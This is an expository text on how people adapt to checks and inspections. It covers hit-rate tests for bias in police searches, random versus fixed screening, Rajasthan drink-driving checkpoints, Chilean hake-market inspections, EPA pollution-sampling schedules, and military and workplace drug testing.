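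In Florida, hit rates were 25% for white drivers, 21% for black drivers and 12% for Hispanic drivers, a difference that would indicate prejudice under the original test. Anwar and Fang compared officers of different races. White troopers searched 0.96% of the white drivers they stopped and found something in 24% of those searches, while black troopers searched 0.27% and found something in 39%. Black troopers also had the lowest search rates and highest hit rates for black and Hispanic drivers. Because this ranking did not depend on the driver's race, Anwar and Fang could not reject the hypothesis that no group of troopers was more prejudiced than another. All the groups could still have been equally prejudiced.

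The objection is weaker in Texas, where Feigenberg and Miller's results suggest that average and marginal hit rates are about the same.

Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, question whether all offenders respond to police. In the original model, police can search any type of driver as often as they like. In practice, they get a close look at only a small share of cars. Suppose a driver gains $1,000 from carrying, the penalty is $4,900, and a search finds what he is carrying 80% of the time. Police would have to search him on 21% of his trips to make him hesitate, according to the formula. If they get a close look at only 10% of cars, they can't search him that often, so he carries on every trip.

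For such people the reward outweighs the risk, so they aren't being reckless. Officers search them at every opportunity and often find contraband, which raises the average hit rate of whatever group they belong to. If one race includes more of them, unprejudiced officers will have a higher hit rate for that race, and equal rates may hide prejudice. Dharmapala and Ross conclude that the Maryland data fit prejudice against black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour, depending on which kinds of driver respond.

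A looser prediction has done better, namely that if officers pick their targets to get hits, the hit rate should rise when they make fewer stops. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke found in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* that it generally did in 2020, when stops fell sharply at the start of the pandemic and again during the George Floyd protests. But such a rise doesn't by itself show that offenders respond to police, because dilution in reverse would also raise the hit rate, as officers making fewer stops left out the people they suspected least.

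### More hits or fewer violations

Officers trying to maximize hits go where the violators are, but if the aim is to reduce violations, they should go where checks deter people, which may be somewhere else.

Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 travellers. With no checks, 10% of group A and 8% of group B would carry contraband. Group A is harder to deter: checking another 1% of the group lowers its carrying rate by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points in group B. The officers can make 2,000 checks and, for simplicity, every check of a carrier finds the contraband.

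| How officers divide the checks | Checks on A | Checks on B | Carriers in A | Carriers in B | Hits | Hit rate | Carriers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each officer chases hits | 1,600 | 400 | 6% | 6% | 120 | 6.0% | 1,200 |
| Same rate for both groups | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 3% | 105 | 5.3% | 1,050 |
| As few carriers as possible | 400 | 1,600 | 9% | 0% | 36 | 1.8% | 900 |

Officers who try to maximize hits check group A four times as often as group B and end up with equal hit rates, as Knowles and colleagues predict. This leaves a third more carriers than the best division of checks would. The best division looks much worse in an annual report, because it produces 36 hits instead of 120 and most of the checks fall on a group in which nobody is carrying anything.

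In a second case, group A starts at 12% and the groups' responses to checks are swapped, so A is easier to deter. Officers who try to maximize hits check 12% of A and 8% of B, and both groups again settle at 6%, with 1,200 carriers in total. But equal checking would now raise the number of carriers to 1,250, and putting every check on A would cut it to 1,000. The best policy is therefore the opposite of the one in the first case, even though the hit rates are the same.

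Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, worked out exactly when making police treat two groups equally reduces crime. His conditions depend on how the two groups' legal earnings compare, because in his model crime tempts people with poor legal prospects. Knowles and colleagues had already noted in the 1999 draft of their paper that fairness and effectiveness sometimes do not conflict.

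Dominitz and Knowles (2005), in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias*, studied what can be inferred from hit rates if police want to minimise crime. Such police move checks around until the last check in each group prevents the same amount of crime, which need not make the hit rates equal. A low hit rate in a heavily searched, high-crime group can still be a sign of prejudice, but only if that group is harder to deter and meets certain other conditions. If it is easier to deter, unprejudiced police may search it more and have a lower hit rate there. Dominitz and Knowles got much the same answer for police who want to minimise unpunished crimes, which they can do by catching people as well as by deterring them.

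In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt uses the difference between hits and deterrence to argue against profiling in general. With a fixed number of officers, more attention to one group means less for everyone else. If the profiled group responds less to policing than the rest of the population, profiling prevents fewer crimes in that group than it adds among everyone else. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book, Shalizi adds that group size matters too. The people who get less attention are usually the majority, so a small rise in their rate of offending can mean many more crimes. The argument assumes only that people have some sense of the risk, not that they plot against the system.

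The argument is mathematically sound, but whether it describes any actual police force is an open question. *Against Prediction* concedes that police search records don't measure how groups differ in their response to policing. Moskos, another reviewer, found the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice. Dominitz and Knowles interpret the earnings data that Persico analysed as suggesting that the high-crime group is easier to deter, which is weak evidence against the argument. But earnings are a distant proxy for how groups respond to policing, and neither side has measured that response directly.

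The argument is also less general than Harcourt's conclusion, because it applies against profiles based on who offends most but still allows profiles based on who is easiest to deter. *Targeting the Majority* (2006) similarly distinguishes people on the margin of offending from members of a group that offends more on average.

Agencies still mostly reward hits. Persico and Todd think a police chief might reasonably settle for this, because he can count the criminals an officer catches but can't observe the crimes the officer prevents.

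### Fixed profiles and random draws

In the inspection game, officers have to check the right number of people and choose them unpredictably. If they checked every fortieth traveller, they would reach the required 2.5%, but people could avoid being checked by counting travellers and timing when they joined the queue.

A fixed profile has a similar weakness. In the original customs hall, the officers' rule about flights and luggage selects 60 of the 200 carriers, so a carrier who knows nothing about the rule faces a 30% chance of a check. If he walks through unchecked, he learns that he will not be checked next time either, as long as the rule, his flight and his luggage stay the same. His risk has dropped from 30% to zero, and the same is true for each of the 140 carriers the rule did not select.

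If the officers drew their 1,000 people at random from all 10,000, every carrier would face a 10% chance of a check. A carrier would learn nothing from getting through unchecked, because each draw is independent. After ten unchecked trips, he would still face a 10% chance on the eleventh.

At first, the random draw produces 16 hits and the profile produces 48. But if the carriers learn the rule and the 60 it used to catch change so that they no longer fit it, the profile's hits fall to zero while the random draw still produces 16. How long the profile keeps its lead depends on how often the same people come back, whether they can tell that the officers have picked them out, and how often the officers change the rule.

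Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued along these lines that the profiling system then used at U.S. airports was less secure than random searches. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a model to test such claims and found that the leak can sometimes help the defenders.

In their model a computer rates each passenger as high or low risk. Everyone goes through basic screening, and those rated high risk get a second, more thorough search. In one example the system has a 60% chance of rating a lone attacker high risk. Basic screening would stop him 20% of the time and the thorough search 85% of the time. He attacks only if he thinks his chance of success is at least 25%.

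If the attacker knows nothing about his rating, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41%, and he goes ahead. Suppose he first makes a harmless trip to see how the system treats him. There is a 60% chance he learns that he would face the thorough search, where his chance of success is only 15%, and he gives up. Otherwise he learns that he would face only basic screening, and he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%, which is lower than the 41% without the trip.

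The result depends on the lowest chance of success the attacker will accept. If he had required 50%, the 41% chance he had without a trial trip would have deterred him, and the trip would have raised the probability of a successful attack from zero to 32%. If he had required only 10%, he would have attacked whatever he learned, and the leak would have made no difference. In this example, the leak helps the defenders against attackers whose minimum is between 15% and 41%, and hurts them against those whose minimum is between 41% and 80%.

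The leak is also more dangerous with a group than with one person, because the system may rate at least one member low risk. Martonosi and Barnett accept this but think critics overstate the danger by assuming an unlimited supply of people whom the system rates independently and the intelligence services can never connect.

They are just as hard on those who put their faith in accurate ratings. If few passengers get a random search, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

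basic detection + chance of a high-risk rating × extra detection from the thorough search

Even a perfect risk rating is useless if the thorough search detects no more than basic screening. The paper's example assumes a 50% chance of a high-risk rating, with detection rates of 20% in basic screening and 50% in the thorough search, for an overall rate of 35%. Improving the screening that everyone undergoes, so that both detection rates rise by one percentage point, raises the overall rate by one point. Making the ratings one point more accurate raises it by only 0.3 points.

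Deterrence can multiply the benefit. If attackers' minimum acceptable chance of success is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, raising the chance that an attempt fails from 35% to 40% lowers the probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because some attackers no longer try. They may attack something other than an aircraft. Martonosi and Barnett say that nobody knows the true values. Their one hard figure for the ratings is discouraging, since the system flagged six of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001.

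In their model, adding random checks to a profile means that a passenger who has discovered that his rating is low can still face the thorough search. If the probability of random selection is 5%, it stays 5% however many trial trips he makes.

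## What happens when people can learn where and when checks take place?

People can't predict where or when a random check will take place, but many checks follow a pattern. Police go back to the same busy road, inspectors come on the same weekday, and the U.S. government publishes a calendar of the days when it will measure air pollution. Economists have studied how people use such patterns in two field experiments, on drink-driving in India and illegal fish sales in Chile, and in a satellite study of U.S. air pollution. In all three, they had evidence about violations beyond what the checks found.

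### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

The drink-driving experiment in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) involved 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in the autumns of 2010 and 2011. The police first ranked the three best spots in each station's area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold all their checkpoints at the best spot, 72 to rotate among the three spots on random days, and 76 to hold no checkpoints, as controls. They also randomly chose how often stations held checkpoints, from one to three times a week, and how long the crackdown lasted, from one to three months.

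Until then, Rajasthan had hardly enforced its drink-driving law. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw police running a checkpoint on only seven, so drivers initially knew little about what a crackdown would involve. At the average checkpoint in the experiment, officers stopped 106 vehicles and caught 1.89 drunk drivers, a hit rate of about 1.8%. They impounded these drivers' vehicles, and the drivers usually paid a court fine of 2,000 rupees, about $50 at the time.

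| Outcome | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk drivers caught per night, for each extra checkpoint a week | down 0.52 | up 0.07 |
| Drunk drivers caught per night, for each week that passes | down 0.10 | down 0.01 |
| Night accidents, compared with controls | down 8% | down 35% |
| Night deaths, compared with controls | down 22% | down 36% |
| Drunk drivers caught on the second road after the crackdown, compared with controls | down 32% | down 63% |

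The declines at the fixed sites are large compared with the average catch of 1.26 a night in the data behind the first two rows. If a fixed site with two checkpoints a week catches about 1.2 drunk drivers a night, the estimate implies about 1.7 a night with one checkpoint a week and 0.7 with three. The weekly catch would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 with the second checkpoint and fall to 2.0 with the third. The estimate is too rough to establish that the third checkpoint reduced the weekly catch, but it probably added much less than the first.

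Dilution could account for part of this, because a station that holds three checkpoints a week can't hold them all on its best night. It can't account for the decline from week to week, since each station was supposed to keep the same frequency throughout. Bored officers or a change of season should have reduced the catch at rotating sites too, but the catch there hardly changed. The remaining explanation is that drivers learned to avoid the fixed site. The difference between fixed and rotating sites is less certain than the decline at fixed sites, though. More than a third of the checkpoints that surveyors went to watch did not take place. If those count as nights with no catches, the decline at fixed sites is less than half as steep, and the difference between fixed and rotating sites is no longer statistically significant.

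The accident figures cover each station's whole area, including roads without checkpoints, and run until 90 days after the crackdown. The paper's abstract attributes a 17% fall in night accidents and a 25% fall in night deaths to rotating checkpoints, but the text gives those figures for all the treated stations together. At the rotating stations alone, night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36%. The fall in accidents and its difference from the fixed stations are both very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths are rarer, and the evidence on them is weaker. The 36% fall is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the difference in deaths between rotating and fixed stations is well short of it. At the fixed stations, neither the fall in accidents nor the fall in deaths is significant.

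A police chief who looked only at the number of drunk drivers caught would have misjudged both strategies. That number dropped under the strategy that did not clearly reduce accidents and held steady under the one that cut them by a third. In some stations, the researchers also replaced the local officers with teams from a reserve force, who were tracked by GPS and told that good work might earn them a better posting. These teams caught about 1.1 more drunk drivers a night, but there is no sign that accidents fell any further in their areas.

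### Where the drivers went

In the week after the crackdown, the researchers asked every station, including the controls, to hold one last checkpoint at its second-best spot. The fixed stations, which had never checked there, caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than the control stations did. They should have caught more if drunk drivers had simply moved to that road. The difference is statistically significant only when the analysis allows for the time since the last regular checkpoint, and the effect seems to wear off after about 39 days. The rotating stations, which had checked the second road before, caught 63% fewer than the controls. Only 109 stations (60%) held the last checkpoint, but the share did not differ detectably between the groups.

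Checks on one road therefore seem to have kept some drunk drivers off another, which is the opposite of displacement. Banerjee and colleagues think other drunk drivers moved to the third road. This is plausible, but the paper reports no counts from that road in the fixed areas, so their claim depends on the accident figures and the model described below.

Sober people avoided the checkpoints as well. At two checkpoints a week, the estimates imply that about a quarter fewer cars and motorcycles used the main road in the fixed areas, and about a third fewer in the rotating areas. Drunk drivers probably make up only 2% or 3% of traffic. The others who avoided the main road may have been driving without a licence or wanted to avoid delay and harassment. So some of the fall in accidents at rotating stations may be due to less traffic rather than less drunk driving. Some people may also have travelled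 earlier, since daytime accidents rose slightly in the rotating areas, though not significantly.

### How a driver learns

Banerjee and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit model to explain these results. The name refers to a gambler who can find out what each slot machine pays only by playing it. Every night a would-be drunk driver chooses one of three roads or stays at home. He doesn't know whether there is a crackdown, how often the police check each road or when they will stop. If he meets a checkpoint, he learns that a crackdown is on and expects more checks on that road. If he drives and meets no checkpoint, he starts to think the crackdown may be over. If he stays at home, he learns nothing, so a bad scare can keep him there for weeks after the police have gone.

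His estimate of the risk on a road follows a simple rule:

expected chance of a check = (a + checkpoints met) / (a + b + trips made)

*a* and *b* describe what he believed beforehand. Their ratio sets his initial expectation, and their sum measures his confidence in it, as if he had already made that many trips. For the second road, Banerjee and colleagues estimate an initial expectation of 12% and a confidence equal to about eight trips. Meeting one checkpoint there raises his expectation to about 21%, and one trip without a checkpoint lowers it to about 11%.

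For the first and third roads, the estimated confidence is practically zero, so a single trip determines what a driver expects there. A driver who meets a checkpoint on the first road expects to meet one every time. If he then tries the third road and sees no police, he concludes that it is safe, which is correct when checkpoints are fixed. In the simulations of fixed checkpoints, drink-driving drops on all three roads in the first days, recovers quickly on the third, and stays low on the second, where drivers are too sure of the danger to experiment.

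Drivers also expected any crackdown to be short. The estimated chance of it ending on any given night was 21%, or even odds that it would be over within three nights. Senior officers told the researchers that earlier traffic campaigns had consisted of one or two checkpoints, which fits this expectation.

The model reproduces the pattern of catches well, but some of its numbers are unreliable. Its estimate of how much drivers lose by meeting the police has a margin of error almost as large as the estimate itself. The model also overstates how well fixed checkpoints worked. In its simulated data, they reduce accidents about 70% as much as rotating ones do, compared with less than a quarter as much in the real data.

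### Whether to announce a campaign

Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to look for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints per station over at most 120 days. They varied only the length of the campaign and the share of checkpoints on the main road.

| What drivers believe at the start | Announced? | Best length | Share on main road | Fall in drink-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they believed in 2010–11 | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
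| What they believed in 2010–11 | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct beliefs about length and places | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct beliefs about length and places | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

Drivers who expect a crackdown to last three nights, and who see little risk on the third road, need to meet the police repeatedly and in different places to learn otherwise. That takes a long campaign on all three roads. If the police announce the campaign, they don't have to reveal it through checkpoints, and the same number of checkpoints reduces drink-driving further.

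The best plan changes once drivers have been through enough campaigns to know how long they last and where police check. The police then only have to let people know that a campaign has started, and the quickest way is to concentrate checkpoints on the main road, where most drunk drivers are. They still need to put a tenth of the checkpoints on the other roads, because experienced drivers would otherwise know that those roads had none.

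These results come from simulations, and nobody has tested the announcement. The researchers considered a randomized test but could not be sure of reaching every driver in time. They compare the last row of the table to what many U.S. police departments do, which is publish the exact place and hour of a checkpoint. The comparison seems doubtful, because the simulated campaign works only if every road carries some risk of a check, and a driver who knows the exact place can take another road. Police might also be tempted to announce campaigns and then not carry them out, which is the same commitment problem as in the inspection game.

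### Illegal fish in Chile

Drunk drivers can avoid a checkpoint by changing their route, but they can't hide alcohol from a breathalyser. Market vendors have more ways to evade inspection, as the Chilean fisheries service, Sernapesca, found when it tried to stop them selling hake. Pacific hake is the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, and overfishing has critically depleted it. Chile bans its capture and sale every September, when it reproduces. The fishing boats are hard to monitor because they go out at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so Sernapesca decided to inspect the street markets instead.

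*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment with these inspections during the September 2015 ban. Vendors travel in groups called circuits. A circuit may sell in one neighbourhood on Wednesdays and Sundays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The study covered 106 circuits in the five central regions of Chile, excluding Santiago, and inspectors visited 83 of them. They visited 39 circuits on a regular timetable and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. Separately, the researchers assigned 34 circuits to frequent visits and 49 to one visit a week. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

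The inspectors' finds could not show how much hake was still on sale, so the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers to pose as ordinary customers, try to buy hake, and note how the vendors sold it. Nobody told the shoppers which markets were being inspected.

Inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Visits on a regular timetable became less effective over the weeks because vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Many vendors also stopped displaying hake but would still sell it from out of sight, so an inspector walking past would have recorded no violation. Random visits worked better, partly because they made it harder for vendors to hide or freeze the fish in time, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the study.

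Frequent visits worked less well than weekly ones, which Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak call somewhat surprising. Their explanation is that vendors learn from each visit both that inspections are common, which discourages them from selling, and how inspectors search, which helps them hide the fish. For instance, a vendor may notice that inspectors rarely look in the coolers at the back of the stall.

Let *v* be his gain from selling, *F* the fine, *p* the chance of a visit as he sees it, *c* the cost of hiding the fish and *g* the chance that hiding works. His expected gains are

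selling openly: v − pF

selling from a hiding place: v − p(1 − g)F − c

Suppose that a day's hake brings in $40, the fine is $200 and hiding the fish costs $5. After a few visits from inspectors, a vendor puts the chance of another at 30%, and he knows so little about how they search that hiding the fish works during only 10% of visits. He expects to lose $20 by selling openly and $19 by hiding the fish, so he sells none. After many visits, he puts the chance of another at 50%, but he has learned enough to make hiding work 70% of the time. He now expects to lose $60 by selling openly but gain $5 by hiding the fish, so he starts selling again, even though he thinks a visit is more likely than before.

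In the model, this reversal is temporary. The simulations show frequent visits deterring more sales than infrequent ones at first, fewer in a middle period, and more again in the long run, when vendors have learned every trick and only the risk of a visit still matters. The experiment lasted one month, which may have fallen largely in the middle period. The ban also lasts only a month, so vendors may never reach the long run unless they remember their tricks from one September to the next.

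The advice to be unpredictable also depends on the number of inspectors. In the model, if there are enough of them, it is best to spread visits evenly across a circuit's markets, so that selling is too risky in all of them. If there are too few, an even spread deters nobody in the long run, and it is better to concentrate on one market and stop sales there.

### Asking the customers instead

Sernapesca also tried to reduce demand, using letters, posters and flyers to ask people in 102 neighbourhoods to respect the ban. In comparison neighbourhoods, 49% of consumers said they had bought hake. J-PAL reports that the campaign lowered this share by 27.5 percentage points, which would be a cut of more than half, but people who had just received a letter about an endangered fish may not have wanted to admit buying it. *Slippery Fish*, an earlier version of the paper (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak,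 2019), put the campaign's gains at two-thirds of those from the most effective inspection scheme.

The campaign was more cost-effective than inspections overall, though infrequent random visits seem to have been the cheapest single way to save fish. The government chose to expand the campaign, which was easier to run. The campaign also has an advantage when vendors adapt, because hiding hake from inspectors doesn't help them sell it to customers who don't want it.

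The hake vendors had adapted within a month, but adaptation can take longer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention a scheme in India to penalise nurses for absence. It worked at first, but health officials had completely undermined it within 18 months. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also cite Ecuador, where the tax authority got better information about firms' revenues. The firms reported higher revenues but raised their reported costs to match, so they paid about the same tax as before.

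### A published calendar

American polluters can look up the sampling schedule, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts each year's dates at the end of the year before. The EPA uses a network of more than 1,200 sites to measure particulate matter, the small particles in smoke, dust and exhaust. Many sites take a sample only every sixth day, since somebody has to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory. By an EPA estimate from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it samples daily. A county whose readings exceed the national limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads.

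Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle levels on the days between samples. Around the 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule, levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the six-day cycle except for a dip on the sampling day.

It is hard to think of another cause that would follow a six-day cycle, and the comparisons also suggest that polluters are responding to the checks. Pollution did not dip around sites that sample every day, or around more than 800 monitors for toxic pollutants, most of which use the same six-day calendar but aren't used to enforce a legal limit. Zou also studied 490 places where a six-day monitor closed. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days had been about 2.1% there, and it disappeared after the closure.

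These closures also suggest that polluters had not been moving their pollution to other days. If they had, pollution on those days should have fallen after the closures, but it hardly changed, while pollution on the former sampling days rose. Polluters seem to have cut back when the monitor was running and carried on as usual otherwise. The monitors therefore reduced pollution a little, but their readings made the air look cleaner than it was.

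The gap was wider than average at the times that matter most to a county. It was close to zero after months of good air and more than 7% when the previous month's readings had been above the annual limit. If particles at ground level vary in step with the satellite measure, samples from monitored days alone understate average pollution by about 1.3% in ordinary times and about 5.5% in months that follow readings above the limit.

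Dozens of factories are unlikely to have coordinated this on their own, and Zou suspects that local governments helped. Many local governments issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy when bad air is expected. Warnings were 10% more likely to start on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Gaps also tended to be larger in counties with many makers of wood products. These manufacturers run their plants at only about 60% of capacity and can easily choose which days to operate, whereas a coal power station usually runs around the clock.

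A secret or random calendar is the obvious remedy, but staff would have to collect filters at short notice, and the local agencies that need to know the dates also have a reason to leak them. Agencies may also get round the rules by shutting monitors down strategically. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for this and found 14 metropolitan areas with suspicious clusters. More frequent sampling looks promising. At sites that sample every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a gap at such sites when no daily monitor was nearby.

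### How fast people learned, and whether they stopped

How quickly people learned depended on how they got the information. Drivers in Rajasthan seem to have learned mostly from their own encounters with police. Banerjee and colleagues found no sudden drop in accidents in the nights after a checkpoint, though there should have been one if word had spread quickly. In the Chilean markets, inspectors went to every fish stall on each visit, so a whole group of vendors could study them at once. American local governments knew the dates of their checks before the year began.

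Whether people stopped or moved depended on how good their alternatives were. In the Rajasthan model, 26% of potential drunk drivers were on the first road on a given night before the crackdown and 21% were on the third, so switching roads was a small sacrifice. Chilean vendors would be in another neighbourhood within days anyway. American polluters could pollute as usual on five days out of six, and they seem to have cut back on the sixth without polluting more on the others.

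More frequent checks had different effects in different places. At Rajasthan's rotating stations, night accidents fell by about 30% with one or two checkpoints a week and 46% with three, though these estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence. In the United States, sampling the air twice as often went with a much smaller gap in pollution between sampled and unsampled days. Extra checks backfired only in Chile, where fish vendors learned from them how to pass an inspection. A breathalyser works as well on a driver's fifth encounter as on his first, and an air filter collects whatever is in the air that day. But a search of a fish stall depends on where the inspector looks, and each visit gave the vendors another chance to watch the inspections.

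## What do decades of drug testing, anti-doping and interdiction show?

The experiments in Rajasthan and Chile lasted weeks or months, which is too short to show how people behave once they are used to the checks. Some screening programmes have run for decades. The U.S. armed forces have tested for drugs at random since the early 1980s, a large American laboratory has published workplace drug-test results since 1989, athletics began systematic blood testing in 2001, and the U.S. government has spent more than 40 years trying to stop cocaine on its way north. These programmes were not randomised experiments, and laws, drug fashions and the people tested changed along with the checks. But each record includes some evidence about violations beyond the hit rate.

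### Random tests in the U.S. armed forces

The Department of Defense began testing urine in 1971 to find drug users and treat them. In 1974 it tried to punish people who tested positive, but a military appeals court stopped it. That obstacle disappeared in 1980, and from 1981 a positive test could end a career. The rules at first differed between services, according to Mehay and Pacula's *The Effectiveness of Workplace Drug Prevention Policies* (1999). Navy and Marine commanders had to test 10% to 20% of their people every month. Army commanders could set their own rate, and soldiers with less than three years' service could stay in the Army after a first offence.

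If the Navy randomly tests 10% of sailors each month, a sailor has a 72% chance of being tested at least once in a year. At 20% a month, the chance is 93%. Catching a drug user takes longer, because the drug has to be in his body on the day of the test. If it would show up on six days in every thirty, testing 10% of sailors a month has a 2% chance of catching him each month, and the average wait is 50 months. Mehay and Pacula cite estimates of this wait that range from one year to ten, and longer for people who time their drug use. They conclude that such a programme mainly deters drug use and that detection is secondary.

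In the forces' own survey, the share of personnel who said they had used an illegal drug in the past month fell from 27.6% in 1980 to 8.9% in 1985 and 3.4% in 1992. Unlike test results, survey answers can include users whom the tests missed. But civilians were also giving up drugs in those years, so testing may not explain the whole decline.

Mehay and Pacula therefore compared military personnel with civilians, adjusting for differences in age, education and family status. Past-month drug use was about 14 percentage points lower in the military in 1995, compared with only 3 points lower around 1980, before the programme, so the estimated effect of the programme is 11 points. Among people aged 17 to 25, the gap grew from 10 points before testing began to 15 points in 1995, so the estimated effect is only 5 points. By these estimates, testing accounts for between a fifth and just under half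 of the 24-point fall in past-month military use between 1980 and 1992. Most of the rest is probably due to the general decline in drug use.

A strict rule can also lower the rate of drug use in a force because drug users leave or never enlist. To check this, Mehay and Pacula used a survey that followed the same young people from 1980 to 1984 and asked whether they had used marijuana in the past year.

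| Group | Used marijuana, 1980 | Used marijuana, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the military at the time | 56.5% | 17.9% |
| All civilians at the time | 45.8% | 32.5% |
| In the military throughout | 48.5% | 13.3% |
| Civilian throughout | 45.9% | 32.0% |

Use in the military as a whole fell by 25 points more than use among civilians. Among people who stayed where they were, the difference was 21 points, so turnover accounts for only about 4 of the 25. (Mehay and Pacula also give the fall among continuous civilians as 7.1 points, but their own rates imply 13.9.)

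The best sign that the tests themselves mattered comes from the Army, which tested less and punished more leniently than the other services. In 1984 the estimated effect in the Army was only a third to a half the size of the effect in the other services. If military culture or recruiting had been the cause, that cause would have had to be weaker in the Army by coincidence.

Some of the fall may be due to lying, since soldiers who could lose their jobs might not trust a questionnaire. Mehay and Pacula concluded that lying was not a major factor, because their estimates hardly changed when they dropped officers, who have the most to lose, from their analysis. This check is fairly weak, because by 1995 enlisted personnel also faced dismissal.

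The survey has also become less reliable. The 2008 edition was anonymous and had a response rate of 70.6%, according to *Influence of Spirituality on Depression, Posttraumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidality*. *Tobacco and Nicotine Use Among Active Component U.S. Military Service Members*, which uses the 2018 edition, warns that a low response rate makes bias more likely.

### Workplace tests since 1989

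Quest Diagnostics (2026), a laboratory company that sells drug tests, publishes a longer series for civilian employers, which gives the share of workplace urine samples that tested positive in each year since 1989. The rate fell from 12.7% in 1989 to 4.8% in 1998 and 3.5% in 2010. It stayed there until 2012, climbed back to 4.6% by 2021, and was 4.3% in 2025. The latest edition covers about 8 million tests, according to *Fentanyl Positivity Falls by Half in U.S. Workplace Drug Tests* (Maurer, 2026).

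These samples do not represent American workers in general. Quest Diagnostics' *Drug use in the American workforce* (2019) explains that the index leaves out tests for rehabilitation and criminal justice, and that it counts positives before a medical reviewer checks them. Some of these may therefore have an innocent explanation, such as a prescription.

The positive rate also depends heavily on why people are tested. In the general workforce, which excludes jobs where federal law requires testing, 31.9% of tests prompted by suspicion were positive in 2025, compared with 10.2% of tests after accidents, 6.1% of random tests and 5.0% of tests on job applicants. At those rates, an employer that tests only applicants and workers suspected of drug use would have an overall positive rate of 7.7% if suspected workers made up 10% of its tests. If it tested many more applicants, so that suspected workers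 made up only 2%, the rate would fall to 5.5% without anyone changing their behaviour.

Dilution of this kind may explain part of the early fall. Mehay and Pacula cite a survey in which the share of medium and large firms with drug testing rose from 32% in 1988 to more than 62% in 1992–93, and say most private firms tested only applicants. National drug use was falling in the same period, and the tests may also have deterred people. All three would lower the rate, and the index has no comparison group for those years to separate their effects.

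The causes of the later rise are clearer, because Quest Diagnostics breaks down the marijuana results according to each state's marijuana law. The table shows the percentage of marijuana tests that were positive.

| State law in 2025 | General workforce, 2017 | General workforce, 2025 | Federally required tests, 2017 | Federally required tests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational use legal | 2.7% | 5.7% | 0.88% | 0.89% |
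| Medical use only | 2.1% | 3.6% | 0.82% | 0.72% |
| Neither | 2.8% | 3.4% | 0.82% | 0.81% |

In the general workforce, the rate more than doubled in states that now allow recreational use and rose much less in states that allow neither recreational nor medical use. More people seem to have used marijuana where it became acceptable, which is drift that has little to do with the screening. The federal column suggests that testing can still hold use down. People in safety-sensitive jobs lived under the same state laws, but their rate rose only temporarily and ended where it had started. However, marijuana users may have avoided those jobs, in which case the tests changed who applied more than how people behaved.

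Job applicants usually know roughly when they will be tested, so they can abstain beforehand. In the general workforce, random tests find more drug use than tests of applicants. Quest Diagnostics' *Fentanyl Positivity Is More Than Seven Times Higher in Random Tests* (2025) reports this gap for fentanyl. But employers who test at random may have a different kind of workforce. In federally required tests, the overall random rate is also slightly lower than the rate for applicants.

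Tests after accidents are better evidence because workers can't predict when they will happen. In federally required tests, about 1.0% of applicants tested positive for marijuana in both 2017 and 2025, while the share testing positive after accidents rose from 1.3% to 1.9%. Some workers may therefore be abstaining only until they are hired.

Hair test results are consistent with this. Hair retains traces of drugs for months, so a short break before the test does not help much. The share of positive hair tests rose from 13.1% in 2021 to 19.1% in 2025, while urine results in the general workforce barely moved. But employers choose which test to buy, so the two tests may cover different people, which weakens the comparison. Differences in who is tested can have a large effect. In saliva tests, the positive rate among applicants fell from 7.3% to 3.2% in 2022 alone, while the rate after accidents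 rose. It is more likely that the mix of employers or drugs changed than that half the drug users among applicants stopped.

Laboratories also look for samples that are not normal human urine ("substituted") or do not give a usable result ("invalid"). These are the figures for the general workforce.

| Result | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
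| Invalid | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 0.46% | 0.43% |
| Substituted | 0.013% | 0.015% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

Substituted samples rose about sevenfold in 2023 and have since fallen by nearly three-quarters. The rate of detected fakes is itself a hit rate, so the fall may mean that fewer people are cheating or that they have become better at avoiding detection. Even if every invalid and substituted sample in 2025 had concealed drug use, counting them as positive would have raised the positive rate only from 5.5% to about 6.0%. That estimate excludes fakes that the laboratory did not detect, and nobody knows how many there were.

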